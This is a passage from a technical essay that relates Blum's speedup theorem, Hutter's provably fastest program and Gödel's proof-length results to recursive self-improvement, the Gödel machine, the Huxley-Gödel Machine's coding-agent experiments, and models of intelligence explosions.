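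Using M doesn't fix the argument either. M keeps up with every program that ZFC proves correct, but ZFC doesn't prove M itself correct. In fact the claim is false for some choices of p₀. Young (1977) proved a theorem in *Optimization among provably equivalent programs* that Sachse-Åkerlind (1983) restates with a correction in *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory*. Let i₀ be any program that S proves to halt on every input, and let R be an overhead factor with the same property. Then there is a program e for the same function as i₀ that can be sped up endlessly. Given any program that S proves equivalent to e, an algorithm finds another that is faster by the margin R, and S proves that the new program is equivalent to e and that it is faster.

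One can prove this by applying Blum's construction to a different list k₀, k₁, k₂, …, which contains the programs that S proves equivalent to e, in the order in which their proofs turn up. The recursion theorem allows e to refer to its own text in this way. Each k_n has the budget h(n+1, x). The budgets are spaced as in Blum's construction, but all are larger than the time needed to run i₀ and list the first x proofs. On input x, e does the following.

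1. It goes through the first x proofs of S and runs each k_n it finds there for its budget.
2. If any of them finishes in time, e outputs one more than the largest of their outputs.
3. Otherwise e runs i₀ and gives its output.

Since k_n is equivalent to e, it can never finish in time on an input where e runs it, because e's output would then differ from k_n's. So e always gives the same output as i₀. This reasoning can be carried out in S for any particular k_n, because S has a proof that k_n is equivalent to e. Hence S proves that e can skip k₀ to k_n without changing its output, and the version of e that skips them is faster than k_n by the margin R. In Blum's original construction, the faster program needs uncomputable facts about cancelled programs, but here S proves that none of the skipped programs is ever cancelled.

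If we take a program for f as i₀ and start M from e, M is within a constant factor of every program in this endless sequence. S cannot prove M equivalent to e, because M would then be in the sequence and the next program would be exponentially faster than M, contradicting that bound. i₀ is also faster than every k_n, and S cannot prove i₀ equivalent to e either.

For other starting programs the claim is true, at least up to some computable overhead. Young also proved that every program has an equivalent one that is optimal, up to a fixed overhead, among all the programs that S proves equivalent to it. Whether there is a fastest program with a proof therefore depends on the starting program as well as on f. If ZFC is consistent, then for any p₀ that halts on every input there is a program that no ZFC-provable program beats by more than a constant factor and an additive constant, but it may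 itself have no proof in ZFC.

### Longer programs and longer axioms

Each faster program in Blum's theorem is longer than the last, and for the function that Helm and Young constructed, the increase in length outgrows every computable function. Hutter's program, by contrast, is nearly the shortest and nearly the fastest of the programs with proofs.

It can stay short because it contains instructions for finding the long programs it is compared with, rather than the programs themselves. Their length affects only the constants in the time bound. But this works only for programs that the search can find. The programs q and q₁ depend on facts that S cannot prove, and these facts have to be written down either in the programs themselves or as axioms.

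M₁ contains the text of S₁, so it is longer than M by the length of the new axioms. An axiom saying that program j is never cancelled takes about log₂ j bits plus a fixed amount. The programs M, M₁, M₂ and so on are all different, and only finitely many programs have any given length, so their lengths grow without limit. Hutter's theorem about length does not show this growth because its additive constant is constant only for a fixed S.

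For Helm and Young's function, no algorithm can even predict how long the next axiom has to be. Let p be any program for that function. Some other program q takes at most the logarithm of p's time on x to run on x + 1. If we add the axiom that q is equivalent to p and start M from p, then M on x + 1 is also faster than p on x, for almost every x. An algorithm that could compute, from p, a bound on the length of some true axiom with this effect would also give a bound on the length of the resulting version of M. Helm and Young proved that no algorithm can bound the length of a program that is faster in this sense.

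### Gödel's shorter proofs

Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that adding an axiom can greatly shorten the proofs of old theorems as well as make new ones provable. Suppose S can neither prove nor refute the sentence a. If a is added as an axiom, then for any sentence b, "a or b" has a proof of a few lines. Without that axiom, S proves "a or b" exactly when b follows from S together with "not a".

Suppose a computable function bounded the length of the shortest proof in S in terms of the length of the short proof that uses a. We could then decide whether b follows from S and "not a" by searching all proofs in S up to that bound. For the usual systems of arithmetic and set theory, no algorithm can decide this. So for any computable bound, some theorem of S has a short proof from the new axiom, but its shortest proof in S exceeds the bound. Van Emde Boas credits a version of this result to Andrzej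 Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski.

This looks much like speedup. Michael Arbib investigated in the 1960s whether the two are the same phenomenon, and van Emde Boas reports that they seem not to be. One can regard a formal system as a program that halts exactly on the system's theorems, with the length of the shortest proof as the running time. A new axiom adds theorems, so the program for the larger system halts on more inputs and computes a different function, whereas Blum's theorem compares programs for the same function. Some extensions are closer to speedup because they prove exactly the same sentences of arithmetic as the original system but have shorter proofs for infinitely many of them. Van Emde Boas nevertheless thinks it highly unlikely that the theorems of any interesting theory have speedup on almost every input.

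The two effects also change different parts of M's time bound. If a new axiom shortens the proof for some rival p from 1,000 bits to 500, the constant c_p shrinks by a factor of more than 2^500, but the term 5 · t_p(x) stays the same. The missing axioms for f make M faster on almost every input because they let M use new rivals.

### Proven time limits

For each rival, M needs a proof that its output is right and a proof of its running time. A missing proof of the running time slows M far less than a missing proof of the output. Sachse-Åkerlind reports an example by Hartmanis and Hopcroft of a Turing machine that takes n² steps on inputs of length n, although S cannot prove that it takes fewer than 2^n. If S can prove that the machine's output is right, M can use the machine's own running time as the bound and stay within a constant factor of it. If S cannot prove this, M may be exponentially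 slower, as with q.

Hartmanis (1979), in *Relations between diagonalization, proof systems, and complexity gaps*, studied which problems remain solvable within a time limit t if S must prove that the machine keeps to the limit. For some computable limits, fewer problems remain. Sachse-Åkerlind proves a general form of this in two steps. First, one can list the machines that S proves keep to t from some named input onwards, and use the list to construct a problem that none of them solves but that another program solves in somewhat more time, g(t). Second, the gap theorem provides limits t for which every program's running time lies between t and g(t) on at most finitely many inputs. For such a t, the program that solves the new problem must already keep to t on all but finitely many inputs, but S cannot prove, for any program that solves the problem, that it keeps to t from some named input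 onwards.

Hartmanis found that memory limits behave differently from time limits. Requiring a proof excludes no problems if the limit is the amount of memory used by some machine that always halts and uses at least n squares on inputs of length n. A machine can mark off the permitted squares before it starts and reject the input if it would need more. This takes no additional memory, and S can prove that the machine keeps to the limit. Keeping track of time in the same way takes extra steps.

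S has to name the input from which the time limit holds. Sachse-Åkerlind shows that for infinitely many limits this requirement excludes some problems, while none are excluded if S only has to prove that such an input exists. M's guarantee has no exceptions because S must prove the time bounds of competing programs for every input.

### The three theorems side by side

The last row of the table applies each theorem to the function f with R(t) = 2^t.

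| | Blum | Levin | Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | a function constructed for a given R | finding an answer that a verifier accepts | any function given by a program or specification p₀ |
| Rivals | all programs for the function | all programs that find an accepted answer | programs that S proves equivalent to p₀, with a proven time bound t_p |
| Overhead | any computable R, chosen before the function | a factor of 2^l(p), applied to the rival's time plus the time for checking | 5 · t_p(x), plus d_p times the time to compute t_p(x), plus c_p |
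| Exceptions | finitely many inputs for each pair of programs | none among inputs that have a solution | none |
| Conclusion | every program has a rival that is faster by the margin R | universal search stays within the overhead of every rival | M stays within the overhead of every rival |
| Applied to f | every program has an exponentially faster rival | checking an answer takes exponentially longer than some programs need to compute it | the programs that are exponentially faster than M have no proof in S |

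## Judging claims that a program can speed itself up without limit

Blum's theorems do not settle whether a program for one of his functions could rewrite itself into faster and faster versions forever. Every program for such a function f has a far faster alternative, which has a far faster alternative in turn, but a self-improving program would still have to find them. Blum's theorem of 1971 shows that no general method can do this, since no algorithm turns every program for f into an R-faster one. That does not rule out endless self-improvement, because a self-improving program only has to speed up its own successive versions, not every program for f.

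### One program that keeps up with every version

We call a program a self-improver for f if, without outside information, it produces a sequence of programs p₁, p₂, p₃, … that all compute f. Each version may write the next, and later versions may use quite different methods, but one algorithm still generates the whole sequence. We can therefore run all the versions in parallel, as in the proof of Blum's corollary about lists.

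Let P be a program that gives every second step to the self-improver and shares the remaining steps among the versions produced so far, with one step in 2^(k+1) going to p_k. If the self-improver takes s_k steps to produce p_k, then, apart from the cost of switching between programs,

T(P, x) ≤ 2 · s_k + 2^(k+1) · T(p_k, x) for every k and x.

For example, if the tenth version appears after a billion steps, P never needs more than two billion steps plus 2,048 times the running time of that version.

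Now let f be one of Blum's functions, built for R(t) = 2^t. Since P computes f, some program q for f satisfies 2^T(q, x) ≤ T(P, x) on almost every input. Apart from the exceptions, q takes at most 1,011 steps on any input where the tenth version takes 2^1000. The self-improver never produces q. If someone supplied q as a new starting point, some program outside the new sequence would again be far faster.

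### Endless acceleration below a permanent limit

A self-improver for Blum's function can still make enormous gains. Suppose it starts with the direct program for g_0, which runs every program numbered below x for its full budget. In the background, the self-improver looks for programs to leave out. If a calculation shows that the construction cancels program j at some input, the next version stores the correct value of f for that input and drops j. If S proves that the construction never cancels j, the next version also drops j. The lowest-numbered remaining program has the largest budget, so dropping it reduces the bound on the running time to at most the base-2 logarithm of the previous bound.

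Suppose the program c, which searches for a contradiction in S, has number 1,000, and the self-improver can settle whether each earlier program is ever cancelled. It can then speed itself up exponentially up to a thousand times. After that it is stuck, because S cannot prove that c is never cancelled, so every later version has to run c for its full budget.

*What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, argues that results such as the undecidability of the halting problem don't prevent self-improvement, because a program can answer "don't know" and move on. This self-improver does that, and it gains a great deal before the unanswered cases stop it.

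Other self-improvers keep getting faster forever but never become as fast as a very simple program. Let W(n) be a tower of n twos, so that W(0) = 1, followed by 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536. On input x, version k waits for W(x−k) steps, or for one step if k is larger than x, and then prints 0. The self-improver produces the next version by adding 1 to k.

| Waiting time on input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
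|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2^65,536 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |

In this endless series of versions, each version's waiting time on almost every input is only the logarithm of the previous version's. But all the versions compute the function that is 0 everywhere, and a program that prints 0 immediately is faster than any of them. An endless series of exponential speedups is therefore no evidence that a function has speedup in Blum's sense.

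The same trick works for Blum's functions. If i₀ is any program for f, version k can wait and then run i₀, with waiting times that grow much faster than the running time of i₀. Each version can again be exponentially faster than the one before. But all of them are slower than i₀, and other programs for f are exponentially faster than i₀.

The program P also shows that such a sequence may have little value. In the example with the towers, P takes fewer than 2^1010 steps on input 1,000, while each of the first 995 versions waits for at least 2^65,536 steps. Whenever each version is exponentially faster than the one before, P is faster than any given version on almost every input, because it stays within a constant factor of the next version. We could have written P at the start, since it contains only the self-improver and a schedule.

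### The information a self-improver lacks

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a proof by Mahoney that the nth version of a self-improving program contains at most on the order of log n bits of information. This is because the first version and n are enough to reconstruct the nth version. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

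The bound is correct for a self-improver without outside information, but it doesn't limit speed. The waiting programs differ only in the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits to write down, and each is exponentially faster than the last. Little information is missing for Blum's functions too, since a program that leaves out the first million programs needs only 20 bits of it. Mahoney's bound easily allows these bits, but no algorithm can keep computing the right ones as more programs are left out.

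Supplying the 20 digits would give the self-improver an exponential speedup. A random guess is right about one time in a million, and the chances get worse with each round because the faster programs have higher numbers.

Yampolskiy also argues that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If an agent can produce a more intelligent agent, he writes, "it would already be as capable as that new agent", since it could produce the new agent as part of solving the problem. This is right about which problems a program can solve at all, but not about speed. The first waiting program can easily be turned into the second, but it is exponentially slower unless it switches. The argument does hold for the whole process P, which includes the self-improver and everything it produces, because P is as fast as each version up to constants.

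### Self-improvement that requires a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it two initial parts, a solver that works on the task and a searcher that looks for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program (including the searcher) and what is known about the environment. They also define a utility function, such as the total reward expected over the machine's lifetime. The searcher looks for a piece of code and a proof that running it now gives higher utility than leaving the program unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may replace any part of the machine, including the searcher.

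If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues the search. It therefore makes a change only if it can prove that the change is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

Hutter's program M can never change its method of searching for proofs, and it requires proofs that hold for every input. The Gödel machine has neither restriction, so it may be able to remove large constant overheads in running time that M could never avoid. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the environment gives a reward each time the machine presses a lever, but the initial solver begins with an extremely long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine would earn more reward by interrupting the set-up phase and starting to press the lever.

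The machine still has to find its first useful proof with the initial searcher, which applies universal search to programs that write proofs. If the programming language has 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/50²⁰ of the search time. The search may therefore take about 10³⁴ times as long as that program takes to write the proof.

Schmidhuber writes that even with unlimited resources, the Gödel machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove", and he refers the reader to Blum's theorem, which he describes as "based on certain incomputable predicates". Hutter similarly states that M avoids Blum's theorem "by ignoring programs without correctness proof". But Schmidhuber begins his answer with "Not at all" when he considers whether Blum's theorem causes problems for the Gödel machine.

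That answer is right if the question is whether the machine can do what its design requires. But the theorem limits how fast the machine can become. Suppose the machine's task is to compute one of Blum's functions, its axioms are true, its utility function rules out wrong answers, and it learns nothing useful from the environment. Then one algorithm produces the whole sequence of its successive versions, all of which are correct programs. Some program for the function is exponentially faster than every version, up to constants, and the machine never switches to it.

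The machine can also change its axioms, but Schmidhuber's example is to add theorems that already follow from the old ones. This can shorten proofs, but it doesn't make any new program provable. Schmidhuber argues that the limits of provability shouldn't worry us, because if an improvement has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". People can, however, adopt a new axiom, such as the consistency of S, or try a program that nobody has proved correct. For Blum's functions, a correct guess about either can give an exponential speedup.

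Schmidhuber offers a better defence when he remarks that a machine with a limited lifetime deals with only a limited number of events. On finitely many inputs, Blum's theorem rules nothing out, and S can verify by calculation which programs the construction cancels up to the largest input. But the straightforward calculation runs those programs for their full budgets, which is the work that the faster program was supposed to save. The calculation saves time overall only if the machine can use the result many times.

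Löb's theorem raises a different difficulty, which Yampolskiy includes among the obstacles to self-improvement. It implies that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Before a Gödel machine installs a new searcher, it has to determine whether the changes that searcher will later make are good, and those changes will rest on proofs in the same system. Speeding up only the solver is less of a problem, because the benefit doesn't depend on later proofs.

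### Self-improvement that allows errors

If each version is allowed to be wrong on finitely many inputs, a self-improving program can keep speeding itself up forever on Blum's functions, because an algorithm can compute the pseudo-speedups. For example, the version after program 7 is the direct program for g_8. If that program has number 1,000,000, the next version is the direct program for g_1,000,001, which may be wrong on up to a million inputs. The budgets guarantee that each version is faster than the last by the margin R on almost every input.

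The errors become much more serious when we follow a single input through the sequence. Only programs u to x−1 can affect g_u(x), so g_u(x) is 1 whenever u is at least x. On input 500, every version from the direct program for g_1,000,001 onwards therefore outputs 1, whatever f(500) is.

So each version is wrong on only finitely many inputs, but for each input there is a point after which all versions answer 1. Since f takes other values on infinitely many inputs, the self-improver eventually gets each of these wrong and never corrects it. Its errors therefore accumulate from version to version. Yampolskiy worries that small errors in self-improving software could build up in this way over many generations until the software fails, much as mutations accumulate in living things.

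### Self-improvement that relies on tests

Recent self-improving programs test whether a change is useful on sample tasks instead of trying to prove it. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compare three such systems: their own, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. In each, a coding agent (a language model with instructions and tools for writing software) modifies its own code. This produces a family tree of agents, and the system must then choose which agents produce the next descendants.

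The two older systems favour agents that score well themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead uses the share of tests passed by an agent and all its descendants together. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 5 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 40. A scores better on its own, but with descendants included, B's share is 70 per cent and A's is 32 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B.

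Wang and colleagues started all three systems from the same agent and allowed each 800 test evaluations. They used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software problems, and a second set of programming problems called Polyglot.

| | SWE-bench tasks solved | Processor hours | Polyglot problems solved | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
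| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

All three systems improved on the initial agent. The best two solved 34 and 32 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, a difference of only two, so the saving in processor time is the clearer result. The new way of choosing agents also predicted the best score among an agent's descendants better than the older ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, its correlation with that score was 0.78, against 0.44 and 0.29 for the older ones, when estimates based on more tests counted for more. Without this weighting, the correlations were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41.

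In a longer run with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks, the number solved rose from 266 (53.2 per cent) to 307 (61.4 per cent). Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on 207 tasks from a related collection to find out whether it had merely adapted to the original ones. It solved 40.1 per cent of them, which was 11 tasks more than its initial ancestor (34.8 per cent) and one more than SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people (39.6 per cent).

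These improvements are real, but they have neither the Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful nor the guarantee that a version is wrong on only finitely many inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true long-term value of each agent's family would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that only the final agent's score matters. The actual system only estimates the long-term value from finitely many tests.

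The limit on self-improvers doesn't apply to these agents either, because their versions aren't all correct programs for one function. If we ran them in parallel and took the first answer, it might be wrong. The experiments also measured how many problems an agent solved, not how its running time grew with input size. The agents changed only their instructions, tools and control programs, while the language model stayed fixed.

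### Faster programs and more capable systems

Blum's theorem compares programs that compute exactly the same function, whereas an AI system can become more capable by doing something new. It can learn from data that its first version didn't have, which may include information that no algorithm could have computed from that version. It can also solve a problem approximately instead of exactly. Finally, it receives only finitely many inputs, and a program with a large enough lookup table can always be fast on those.

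A growing system also needs time for each round of improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the possibility that AI systems speed up the development of their successors so much that some measure of their ability reaches infinity in a finite time. Many models of this process are differential equations, which treat improvement as continuous. For example, if ability A starts at 1 and grows at the rate A², it reaches infinity at time 1. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each add A², ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Ability then grows extremely fast but is still finite after every round.

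Ord proves that growth in rounds becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

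The first condition is harder to meet. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so even multiplying ability A by 2^A in every round never produces infinite ability in finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and adding just 1/n to ability in the nth round is enough for it to grow without limit in that time. A self-improver that runs on a computer of fixed speed cannot meet the first condition, because every round takes at least one step.

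Ord thinks real rounds probably can't become arbitrarily short. They range from decades for a new chip-printing technology to months for training a language model and seconds for changing an agent's control program. The shortest rounds probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Such growth could still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

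No finite set of measurements can confirm that growth will reach infinity in a finite time, just as none can confirm a claim about almost every input. Suppose an AI system's ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every time.

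The choice of measure can also mislead. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.99 per cent right makes a mistake about once in 10,000. At 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, although the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. A program could likewise get faster without limit while the system remained poor at everything else. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help in areas where there is no clear way to rate the results.

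### Do computational limits stop self-improvement?

Yampolskiy lists several limits that no self-improving system can escape. Physics restricts how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can perform. Some problems are unsolvable, and others already have perfect solutions. Researchers have solved draughts (checkers), for instance, so no program can play it better than the best existing one. He adds that if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

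The last claim is too strong, because P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms that solve every instance exactly. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the travelling salesman problem as an example. No known algorithm solves it in polynomial time, but researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. Better algorithms can improve such results without more hardware.

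Gwern was responding to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that the difficulty of designing intelligence might increase with the square of the level reached. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it would then design a successor only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which gives 100 per cent, and could also use more computers. Improvement also does not have to continue forever to matter, as long as it ends well above the human level.

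Small advantages can also add up. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94 per cent of its games against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern concludes that complexity classes "offer little guidance" about what AI systems can do. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from such limits that AI must remain weak. But it doesn't show that any particular system will improve, which depends on what improvements exist and how hard they are to find.

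Yampolskiy gives an example in which the gains from self-improvement soon run out. A program that optimizes other programs might become 20 per cent faster the first time it is applied to its own code, 3 per cent faster the second time, and after a few more rounds stop improving. He also suggests that all self-improving systems might converge on the same design, the smallest program with the greatest possible intelligence, but he says this could fail if intelligence has no upper limit. Programs for the functions in Blum's theorem could not converge on a fastest one, because none exists.

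The two writers largely agree on how much room is left for improvement. Yampolskiy thinks we are probably still very far from the ultimate limits, with "plenty of room for improvement at the top", so a system that eventually stopped improving could still seem superintelligent to us. Van Emde Boas took a practical view of Blum's theorem in 1975, observing that it hadn't stopped people from improving their optimizing compilers, just as Gödel's theorem hadn't stopped mathematicians from proving theorems.
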